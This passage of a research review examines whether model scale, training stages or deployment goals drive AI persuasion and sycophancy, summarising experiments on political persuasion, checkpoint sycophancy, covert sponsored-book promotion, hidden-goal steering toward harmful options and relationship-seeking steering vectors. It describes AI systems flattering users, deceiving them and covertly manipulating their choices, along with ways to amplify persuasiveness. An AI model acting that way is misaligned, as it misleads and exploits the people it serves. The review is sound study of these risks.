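| Llama 3 | 405 | 15 | 36,450 | 8.70 |

The line that best fits these models is

effect ≈ 0.43 + 1.83 log₁₀(C / 10²¹),

where C is the pretraining compute. Each tenfold increase in compute brought another 1.83 points, with a 95% interval from 1.42 to 2.25. Returns still diminish on this line, because each further 1.83 points costs ten times as much compute as the last.

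People abandoned the weakest models more often, which could have distorted the comparison. Of those who talked to the smallest Qwen model, 10.6% left before the final questions, compared with 3.1% of the control group. But the slope was still 1.83 when the researchers assumed that everyone who left had kept their original opinion.

With all the models pooled, including commercial ones, the gain was 1.59 points per tenfold increase (1.07 to 2.13). Among models that had only their developers' own post-training, it was 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85). That interval includes both no effect and a slope like that of the ten matched models, although a direct comparison found that the two slopes differed. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, then among the largest models, moved people by 10.51 and 9.05 points. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025, probably a much smaller model, moved them by 11.76.

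The ten matched models are the best evidence that scale increases influence. Because they share a recipe, we can rule out the most obvious alternative explanation, that larger models persuade better only because their developers tuned them better.

### Gains from training and prompts

The same experiments show how much influence a developer can add without a larger model. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two as equal in size, though OpenAI has not published the size of either, and attribute the difference to post-training. They point out that it exceeds the 3.19 points their pooled line predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. But the 3.50 figure includes conversations in which the researchers had added their own persuasion method to both versions. Without that method, the difference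 was 3.15 points, about the same as the predicted gain from the hundredfold increase.

Qwen1.5-72B, whose size is known, allows a similar comparison. It moved people by 6.26 points with the researchers' chat tuning and by 8.68 points with Alibaba's post-training. That 2.42-point difference is larger than the gain the line predicts for a tenfold increase in compute.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained for persuasion directly, using two methods on the smallest and largest Llama models. One was supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most successful conversations from the first experiment. The other was a reward model, which had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the user. At each turn the Llama model wrote at least twelve possible replies, and the user saw the one with the highest predicted effect. Each Llama model ran with neither method,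 with one, or with both:

| Post-training | Llama 8B (points) | Llama 405B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat tuning only | 5.93 | 7.64 |
| With fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | 6.72 | 7.81 |
| With reward model | 8.97 | 9.76 |
| With both | 9.07 | 9.93 |

Across both sizes, the reward model added 2.32 points. Fine-tuning added 0.26, which could be chance. Moving from the smaller Llama model to the larger one, which used fifty times the compute, added 1.71 points with chat tuning alone and 0.79 with the reward model. The same step added 3.46 points in the first experiment. That experiment used ten political positions and the second used nearly 700, so the gain from size may depend on the subject.

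Kobi Hackenburg, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), says that fine-tuning can make even tiny models, which anyone can obtain, as persuasive as the largest commercial systems. When the reward model chose its replies, the 8-billion-parameter Llama matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.55 in that experiment. Llama scored only 6.72 when it was instead fine-tuned on persuasive conversations. The reward model was a fine-tuned copy of GPT-4o, so a large model chose every reply that the small one sent. The result shows that a small model can write replies as persuasive as a large model's if a good enough selector picks them.

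The reward model added less to commercial models, an average of 0.63 points. The researchers suggest this is because these models' replies vary less, which leaves less to choose between.

Instructions mattered about as much as the reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The most effective told the model to focus on facts and evidence, especially those the user was unlikely to know. It shifted people's views by 10.60 points, against 8.34 for a basic prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Telling the model to listen first and argue later was 1.53 points less persuasive than the basic prompt. Giving the model personal information about the user, such as their politics and their reasons for their view, added only 0.43 points.

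### Parameters, tokens and family

"Scale" in the ten-model comparison means training compute, which depends on both the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D) by the formula C ≈ 6ND. A small model trained on a lot of text can therefore use as much compute as a large model trained on less. Llama 8B has a quarter of Qwen 32B's parameters but nearly four times the training tokens, so their compute is almost equal. Yet Qwen moved people by 7.35 points and Llama by 5.24, a larger difference than the gain from a tenfold increase in compute.

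One explanation is that parameters matter more for persuasion than training tokens do. Qwen 7B and Llama 8B fit this explanation, since they are similar in size and scored 5.44 and 5.24, although Llama was trained on almost four times as much text. Qwen 72B and Llama 70B fit it less well, since they are also similar in size but Llama, trained on five times as many tokens, scored 1.69 points higher. The models in each pair also come from different families, so they differ in the content of their training text and perhaps in how well they responded to the chat tuning. Comparing these ten models therefore can't isolate the effect of training tokens.

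The results are more informative about parameters. The three Llama models were all trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so they differ mainly in number of parameters. Their scores rise from 5.24 to 7.95 to 8.70, or about 2.0 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The rate is almost the same for the three smallest Qwen models, which were all trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. The Qwen models trained on 4 trillion tokens also improve overall, from 5.44 at 7 billion parameters to 7.35 at 32 billion, with a dip in between. A series of three models is short, but the agreement between families makes it hard to dismiss size as a cause.

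How far the trend continues is less certain. Most of Llama's gain came between 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the step from 70 to 405 billion added only 0.75 points. Hackenburg and colleagues compared their straight line with a flexible curve. The curve predicted the uniformly tuned models somewhat better, but not significantly, so they kept the line. Their forecasts for models with ten or a hundred times the compute depend on that choice.

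The forecasts also depend on guesses about how much compute commercial models used. The study's main table lists about 38,100 × 10²¹ operations for GPT-4o, but a table in its supplement lists about 153,000 × 10²¹. The figure for GPT-4.5 is based on industry insiders' remarks that it took about ten times the compute of GPT-4. Errors in these estimates may help explain why size predicted so little among commercial models.

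### Newer studies of persuasion and size

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) also found that persuasion improved with model size. It tested several sizes of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models alongside DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The last three were the most persuasive, with single messages and over several exchanges. But they differ from the others in post-training as well as size, and the makers of Claude and GPT-4o don't disclose their models' sizes. The result could therefore partly reflect differences in post-training, a confound that Hackenburg and colleagues used identical tuning to avoid.

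*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. None of the choice of model, the design of the conversation or the subject significantly predicted persuasiveness, but together they explained about 82% of the variation between studies. With only 12 estimates, several factors together can fit the data closely by chance, and the analysis is too small to show that the model makes no difference.

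*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) challenges the case for scale more directly. The researchers randomly assigned 835 Americans to read either neutral texts or arguments by one of four models on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation. One model was GPT-4, and the other three were versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained the first version on conspiracy websites, mainly to stop it refusing requests to persuade. They trained the second further on persuasive arguments, and the third had both of these stages followed by preference optimisation. All four models tailored their arguments to the reader's profile.

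The 8-billion-parameter model's arguments shifted readers' attitudes by 0.178 on a rating scale after it was trained on persuasion, and by 0.185 when preference optimisation was added. GPT-4's arguments shifted them by 0.055, about the same as the neutral texts (0.056). The smaller model therefore shifted attitudes about three times as much as GPT-4, which is widely thought to be far larger.

GPT-4's failure is strange, however, because a single written message from GPT-4o in the first *Science* experiment moved people by about six points out of 100 compared with the control group. GPT-4 may have done badly in the newer study because of its prompt or the way it used the profiles. The two studies also had different results for fine-tuning on persuasive examples, which helped in one and made little difference in the other. Dalmiere and colleagues measured the gain against a model that had just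 been trained on conspiracy websites (0.103), which may have had more room to improve than a model with ordinary chat tuning. They did not preregister the study, and the effects depended on readers' initial attitudes. The study supports the view that training can outweigh size, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens.

### Ability to persuade and changes in what people want

All the models in the *Science* experiments had instructions to persuade, so the results show how well models of different sizes persuade when instructed to. Part of the larger models' advantage may come from following instructions better. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter model changed its language less than larger models did when told to be more or less persuasive. The earlier finding about coherence and staying on topic is also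 consistent with this explanation. If an operator asked for a balanced account of both sides, a larger model might well be better at that too.

The shoe shop's assistant has not been told to persuade anyone, though a commission may have shaped its training. These experiments suggest that if a larger and a smaller model both steered customers, the larger one would do it better. They don't show that a larger model would start steering customers without being told to.

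The outcome also doesn't directly measure a change in what people want. Supporting a policy is a form of approval, so it fits the broad definition of preference capture, and people moved towards the position the model was instructed to promote. But the rating averaged three questions, one of which asked whether the policy would have good consequences. A person can change their answer to that question after learning something about heating bills, while still caring about the same things.

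A change in beliefs is the more likely explanation, given how the models persuaded people. Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences between conditions. Many of the claims were wrong. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had a share of accurate claims 12.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor's. Among models with identical tuning, larger ones were more accurate, so size and post-training had opposite effects on accuracy.

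Much of the change also faded within a month. People who had talked to GPT-4o kept between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect. The first group had moved by 8.80 points and was still 3.17 points from the control group. People who had only read a message had moved by 6.05 points and kept 3.00, so the advantage of conversation had almost disappeared. The follow-up covered only one model, GPT-4o, and a larger model's extra influence might fade in the same way.

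## The case for training: the same model before and after each stage

The persuasion experiments showed that developers can make a model much more persuasive through post-training, without making it larger. To find out which stage of training matters, researchers take the saved checkpoints of one model, give them all the same test, and credit each stage with the change in score that follows it. The total change is then a sum:

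final − base = (SFT − base) + (preference − SFT) + (final − preference).

Olmo 3, the 7-billion-parameter transformer that Merrill and colleagues compared with their hybrid, sided with the user more often after each stage of training. On the opinion test of Perez and colleagues, the base model did so 71.6% of the time. SFT raised the rate by 8.0 points to 79.6%, preference optimisation by 2.2 points to 81.8%, and the last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, by 11.7 points to 93.5%. All four checkpoints have the same architecture and number of parameters, so neither can explain the differences.

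Many researchers attribute sycophancy to preference optimisation, but others attribute it to supervised fine-tuning or pretraining. Their evidence concerns how easily a user sways a model, so it is relevant to preference capture only through one mechanism, in which rewarding models for users' approval leads them to give validating replies.

### Rewards for agreement

The case against preference optimisation goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found that people comparing two replies tended to prefer the one that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. A reward model trained on such judgements will score agreement highly, and a chatbot trained on those scores will agree more.

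Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. RLHF usually trades reward against distance from the starting model, and the ideal solution to that trade-off is

π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^{βr(x, y)} / Z(x).

Here x is the prompt, y a reply, r its reward and β the strength of the optimisation, while Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimisation multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose a user states a false belief, agreeing replies earn one point more than correcting ones, and β is 1. A model that agreed half the time before optimisation will agree 73% of the time afterwards, but one that agreed 1% of the time will rise only to 2.7%.

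When optimisation is weak, the change in the rate of agreement is approximately

β · p(1 − p) · (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting),

where p is the original rate. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero for a model that almost never agrees with a false belief, so the effect of preference optimisation depends on what earlier stages have left behind. When optimisation is strong, averages matter less. A few agreeing replies with very high rewards can then increase sycophancy even if agreeing replies earn less on average.

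The reward gap comes from the raters' choices, but it doesn't simply follow the majority. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual formula for turning comparisons into rewards, the gap depends on the average log-odds that an agreeing reply beats a correcting one. Suppose agreeing replies have a 60% chance of winning in nine out of ten pairings, but only a 1% chance in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. The average log-odds is then about −0.09, so correcting replies get a slightly higher reward on average.

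Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favour agreement with the user. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated and scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, much as Hackenburg and colleagues did for persuasion. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it where the reward favoured correction.

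This is good evidence that the reward determines the direction of the change. But correction received a higher reward on most prompts, so the theory doesn't imply that preference optimisation must make a model more sycophantic overall.

The theory also suggests an ablation that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising but did not train a model with it. They report that Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar agreement signal when choosing among replies.

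They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, because someone with a misconception tends to prefer a reply that repeats it. The man who asks about his brother's wedding and then clicks the thumbs-up is rating a reply to his own prompt.

### Preference data without visible flattery

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) also blame the preference stage, but for a different reason. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer correctly, then objected in one of eleven ways, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that a textbook disagreed. Olmo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed about the same through the final stage.

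This effect arose without human raters. For nearly half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, its developers used a large model, Qwen3-32B, to write the preferred reply and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, to write the rejected reply. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 judged replies from a pool of 23 models. In the researchers' test, Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B.

Blank and colleagues retrained the SFT checkpoint on different versions of this data. Training on the Qwen pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's replies became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. Both runs used the same prompts, replies, training method and starting checkpoint, so the labels must have caused the difference.

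Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Six other methods that learn from both preferred and rejected replies raised it at least as much as DPO. This suggests that the contrast between the replies matters more than the content of the preferred ones.

The data contained almost no visible flattery. A judging model labeled 5.9% of preferred replies and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a false premise, that reply was preferred 10.6% of the time, so a simple reward for agreement can't explain the result. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not reduce sycophancy, while 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to reproduce the full effect. This suggests the signal is spread thinly across the dataset.

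Blank and colleagues think the student model picks up the difference in sycophancy between its two teacher models. They trained 15 students with different pairs of teachers, and the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. But both teachers in a pair came from the same model family, in which the larger model is often more sycophantic, so the students may instead have learned some other difference between large and small models.

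DPO doesn't always increase sycophancy. In Tülu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, sycophancy fell slightly at the DPO stage, where the preference labels came from GPT-4-class judges rather than a fixed pair of teachers. When the researchers replaced this preference data with replies from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

### Sycophancy before the preference stage

Yang and colleagues argue that pretraining and SFT do most of the damage. They ran SycEval, the opinion test and ELEPHANT on every main checkpoint of Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. The scores are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic:

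| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimisation | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval (right to wrong) | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion test | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
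| | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-optimised one. Preference optimisation raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points.

The 92% figure shows that these models were already sycophantic before preference optimisation, but not that SFT made them so. On SycEval, the base models scored higher than the preference-optimised ones. The figure is also calculated from a baseline of zero, whereas a model with no tendency to agree would score about 50% on the opinion test. With a baseline of 50%, Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint had 68% of the final model's sycophancy, rather than 85%.

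On SycEval, the test with factual answers, sycophancy rates fell from base to SFT in all three families, which is evidence against SFT as the cause. But the fall came entirely from mathematics, where the rate dropped by 27 to 30 points. On medical questions, it rose by about 20 points in SmolLM3 and 18 in Tülu 3, and barely changed in Olmo 3. The result also depends on the starting point. SFT more than doubled SmolLM3's rate compared with its mid-training checkpoint, which comes between base and SFT and scored 24.5%.

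Olmo 3's score on the opinion test rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during reinforcement learning on checkable problems. This stage came after both SFT and preference optimisation, so neither explains the increase. On political questions alone, the score rose from 75.2% to 93.0%. The same kind of training added only 1.5 points to Tülu 3's score, so it doesn't always have this effect.

ELEPHANT provides the clearest evidence that SFT makes models more likely to validate users. Olmo 3's base model validated the user in 47% of its coherent replies to requests for advice, and its SFT checkpoint did so in 84%. Human advisers did so in 19%. However, the base models already often accepted the user's framing.

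The ELEPHANT averages leave out some large effects of preference optimisation. On the Reddit posts, it made Olmo 3 validate users more often (up 13.6 points) and avoid giving direct guidance more often (up 18.1), but accept users' framing less often (down 17.2). The average in the table includes only the first of these changes.

### Scoring the training data

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They took 450 questions from the opinion test and recorded each model's internal activity when it gave the answer that agreed with the user, and again when it gave the other answer. The average difference between the two is a direction in the space of the model's internal activity:

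v = average of [a(p, c₊) − a(p, c₋)],

where a is the activity at the answer, p the question, c₊ the agreeing answer and c₋ the other one. They then ran samples of training data through the model and scored each example x by how far its activity pointed that way:

s(x) = (ā(x) − μ) · v̂,

where ā(x) is the average activity over the example, μ the average over all the sampled data, and v̂ the direction scaled to length 1.

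SFT and preference examples had similar average sycophancy scores in SmolLM3. Preference data scored higher in Olmo 3, while SFT data scored higher in Tülu 3. But the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family came from SFT. The researchers conclude that models probably get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

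The researchers acknowledge that a high score doesn't show that an example teaches sycophancy. A typical example from Olmo 3's highest-scoring dataset is a math problem about a farmer, Mr. Johnson, who weighs his cows because he doubts a news report. High-scoring data often contained named people and cheerful words, so the direction may partly track style.

The direction is also an uncertain measure of sycophancy. Adding it to the models' activations made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 much more sycophantic in open-ended replies, but hardly changed Olmo 3 at the layer used for scoring. For Tülu 3, the base model and the final model gave very different rankings of the datasets (rank correlation 0.18).

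The number of examples is also a poor guide to their influence, because preference optimisation learns from the difference between two replies. In all three families, the preferred replies scored higher for sycophancy than the rejected ones, so preference optimisation was pushing the models towards it. Blank and colleagues reduced sycophancy from 35% to 0.6% without changing the text of any reply.

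### Directions that form early in pretraining

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) trace the tendency back much further. They had 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 continue stories about a character who was a flatterer in some versions and the opposite in others. They kept only the coherent continuations that fitted the description, and took the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds as a direction for sycophancy. They found directions for evil, rudeness and humour in the same way.

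Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They might exist even earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text. Adding an early sycophancy direction to the finished chatbot's activity still made its replies more sycophantic, even though the earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining (1 would mean they pointed the same way). The researchers found broadly similar results in another model, Apertus-8B.

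Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates these traits and post-training only strengthens or weakens them. In Olmo 3, the sycophancy direction had less effect after DPO, which they interpret as suppression. This need not contradict the rise from 12% to 32% that Blank and colleagues found at the same stage, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured how far they could push a model towards flattery, not how often it flattered people without a push.

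A model trained on novels needs some way to represent a flatterer to predict what he will say next. It could represent one well and still rarely flatter its users. The study is therefore good evidence that pretraining gives a model representations it could use to be sycophantic, but weak evidence that pretraining makes a chatbot sycophantic.

### How much a model yields, and on which questions

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested the behaviour of 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, where a lineage is the path from one base model to one finished model. Each test began with a short moral account, such as one in which the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict, "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in the other, so that every checkpoint started from the same answer.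 The user then stated an opinion, challenged the verdict or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict.

The neutral remark is an important control, because models often change their verdict without any pressure. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 had an average probability of 46% of doing so. The effect of an opposing opinion is therefore

S = ½ Σ_r [flip(r, opposing opinion) − flip(r, neutral remark)],

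where r is the planted verdict and flip is the probability that the model abandons it.

In most lineages, models yielded to users before post-training began, but the timing varied. Olmo 3's score rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of the start of mid-training, when its developers introduced data containing instructions. K2-Horizon yielded from its first public checkpoint. Apertus's score stayed low until SFT, which raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. From base to finished model, the score rose in some lineages and fell in others, typically by 0.11. Of two Olmo 3 versions trained from the same base, the reasoning version yielded more than the base and the ordinary chatbot yielded less.

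The average says little about which questions a model yields on. Huang and Cai tested how well an earlier checkpoint predicts the questions on which the finished model is most sensitive to pressure. Some verdicts are easy to dislodge even without pressure, so they first predicted the pattern from the checkpoint's unpressured answers, then added its responses to pressure:

I = 1 − (error with both) / (error with unpressured answers alone).

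A value of 0 means that the earlier responses to pressure add nothing, and 1 means that they predict the finished model's pattern perfectly.

Base models had a median score of 0.03, and none in the main comparison scored above 0.31. The base models' unpressured answers were more informative, and alone explained up to 45% of the variation in the finished model's pattern in the three training routes examined most closely. SFT checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 scored between 0.39 and 0.89, and their DPO checkpoints scored between 0.78 and 0.97. The high DPO scores are less surprising given that later training changed these models little. An older model, Olmo 2 32B, was an exception, and acquired most of its pattern during the reinforcement learning that followed DPO.

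Comparing models that share a base gives stronger evidence that post-training creates the pattern. For Tülu 3 8B, the model's own preference-optimised checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while a different chatbot built from the same Llama base removed 19%. In the peanut case, an opposing opinion raised the probability of a flip from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes-3, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's own chatbot. Both models came from the same 8-billion-parameter base, so the difference must come from what happened after pretraining.

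These results are consistent with parts of all three explanations. Pretraining and mid-training can make a model give in to users, while post-training adjusts how much it gives in and largely determines on which topics. Two chatbots with the same average score could therefore affect their users differently, since one might give in about medical treatment and the other about family quarrels.

### Confounds in comparing stages

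The training stages almost always come in the same order, so the measured effect of preference optimisation is usually its effect on a model that has already been through SFT. SmolLM3 already scored 91.8% on the opinion test after SFT, so preference optimisation could add at most 8.2 points. Separating the effects of the stages would also require models that skip one. Huang and Cai had five versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, and in these the base predicted much more of the final pattern (0.33 to 0.94). This suggests that SFT and DPO cause much of the change from the base model's pattern, but none of the five went straight to preference optimisation.

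Each stage changes both the data and the loss (the quantity that training reduces) at once. If sycophancy rises at DPO, comparing checkpoints can't show which change caused it. The retraining experiments by Blank and colleagues can, because they vary the labels and the training method separately.

The stage names can also be misleading. Olmo 3's base model was already trained on instructions during mid-training, so some of the apparent effect of pretraining may come from SFT-style data. Apertus also had instruction-style text in its pretraining data, but its results stayed low until SFT, so such text doesn't always have the same effect. Olmo 3's ordinary chatbot started from the reasoning version's SFT checkpoint, so its step from base to SFT covers two rounds of fine-tuning.

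Base models are hard to test fairly. On ELEPHANT, only 15–48% of their replies were coherent and relevant enough to keep, against more than 90% for most later checkpoints. Filtering reduced the apparent rise in Olmo 3's rate of validation in advice after SFT from 57.5 points to 37.0, but it can't reveal how the base model would have treated the user in the replies that made no sense. When asked for a one-word verdict on the Reddit posts, the Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 base models each gave almost the same answer whatever the post said. Olmo 3's sided with the poster 99.7% of the time, and SmolLM3's did so 0.2% of the time.

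Even a test with fixed questions may not give comparable scores before and after a training stage. SycEval's main score counts only the questions that a checkpoint first answered correctly, and that set changes as the model learns. Blank and colleagues avoided this problem by using only questions that every model answered correctly, and Huang and Cai avoided it by planting the first answer. A stage can also change how often a model flips by altering either its lead (how far it favours its own answer) or the push from the user's suggestion.

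Finally, one model's training can carry over into another's. Much of the SFT data in these recipes came from frontier models that had already been through preference optimisation. If those models wrote flattering examples, a model trained on them could learn through SFT a habit that preference optimisation had created in the frontier models. Yang and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it directly, because the frontier models' developers have not published their recipes.

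## The case for the deployment objective: one model given different goals

The shoe shop described earlier could change its assistant's goal from finding each customer a pair that fits to selling the expensive pairs by editing one line of its instructions, without retraining the model. If customers who talk to the second version end up wanting more expensive shoes than those who talk to the first, architecture, scale and training can't explain the difference, because both versions use the same model.

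On this view, preference capture is an operator's choice, and the change in users should follow the goal.

Researchers have changed the goal in three ways. Two leave the model's weights unchanged: stating the goal in a prompt, and adding a steering vector to the network's internal activity. The third changes the weights by training the same starting model on a new reward, such as users' thumbs-up clicks.

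### Goals written into a prompt

The clearest test of a prompted goal is a shopping experiment. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to pick one book from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used a search page. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five recent models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The researchers' software randomly chose a fifth of the books on display to be "sponsored".

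After choosing, readers said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column gives the average share of those guesses that were right, counting readers who noticed no bias as zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
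| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The second and third conditions had the same interface, models and order of books. They differed only in the instruction to persuade, which added 34.4 points. Sponsored books were chosen at random for each reader, so the extra choices must have followed the model's goal rather than the quality of the books.

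The models described sponsored and other books in almost the same language without the instruction, but with it they wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book and added caveats to the other books. Conversations with more of these caveats ended in a sponsored choice more often, but the caveats may not be the reason, because the researchers did not vary them directly.

Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models in any condition, which suggests that the goal mattered more than which company trained the model. But each model had only about 80 readers per condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten points.

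To test whether readers actually wanted the books they had chosen, the researchers offered each of them a dollar instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of readers in each condition kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. The researchers take this as a sign of genuine conviction, and readers do seem to have valued a book no less when they had been persuaded to choose it. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in the persuasion conditions and by 1.2 points on the search page. But even before this disclosure, most readers in every condition took the dollar, so few can have wanted their book very much. And because people choosing among unfamiliar books have to rely on descriptions, the chatbot may have changed readers' beliefs about which book would suit them without changing their taste in books.

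In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people consider problems such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated their preference for each option, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

One version of GPT-4o had instructions to serve the user's interests. A second had a hidden goal, scored in its prompt as 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for another and none for the good option. A third had the same goal and a list of established psychological tactics. In the financial problems, people moved to a harmful option in 28.3% of cases with the neutral version, 61.4% with the hidden goal and 59.6% with the goal and tactics. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8%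 and 62.3% for the first two.) In the emotional problems, the figures were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough and that tactics add little. But the hidden goal may not explain all of the difference between the manipulative and neutral versions. Both manipulative versions also reasoned about the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before each reply, and the paper does not describe this step for the neutral version. Participants were also judging unbranded products on behalf of an imaginary user, so their ratings reflect what they would recommend at least as much as what they wanted.

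A much larger set of experiments at Google DeepMind separates the goal from the tactics more cleanly. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. About two-thirds of them talked to Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and in each conversation the model had a covert goal of promoting one side. For half of these people, the researchers also instructed the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive.

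In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the first version contained a manipulative tactic, against 8.8% from the second, which had only the goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views. On investments, the tactics helped on one of four measures. On supplements, they helped more, and the second version was worse than a set of printed cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

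These results are consistent with the finding that tactics often add little, but they can't show how much the goal itself contributes, because every version of Gemini had a goal and the control group read cards that also favoured one side. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise compared eight prompts that were all instructions to persuade.

It isn't surprising that a model persuades people when instructed to. In the book experiment, the models that only displayed sponsored books first did not start promoting them. This fits the claim that capture is the operator's choice, but it does not show what happens when an operator gives a vaguer goal, such as higher revenue or more returning users.

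### A dial for warmth

The prompt trials measured people's choices and ratings right after a conversation, but capture might take weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues followed people for a month and varied how hard a chatbot tried to form a relationship with them.

The researchers first had language models write a large set of paired replies to the same messages. One reply in each pair was relationship-seeking: it joked, claimed feelings or experiences, or took a personal interest in the user. The other was formal and impersonal. They then trained a vector v that made the first kind of reply more likely when added to the model's internal activity, and the second kind more likely when subtracted. In the trial, the activity at the 31st layer of Llama-3.1-70B became

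original activity + λv,

where λ was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0 the model behaved as usual. The weights were identical at all five settings.

A prompt could also make a model friendlier, but less precisely. On a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, each unit of λ added 2.39 points, while equivalent changes to the prompt's wording added 1.83 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 for GPT-4o. When simulated users asked for a different manner partway through a conversation, prompted models shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points, and strongly steered ones by less than 0.25. In a preliminary study, 297 people noticed the increase in warmth and found the replies just as coherent.

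For the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a value of λ, a subject (their emotional life or UK policy) and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people talked to the model in a single session and answered questions again roughly a month later.

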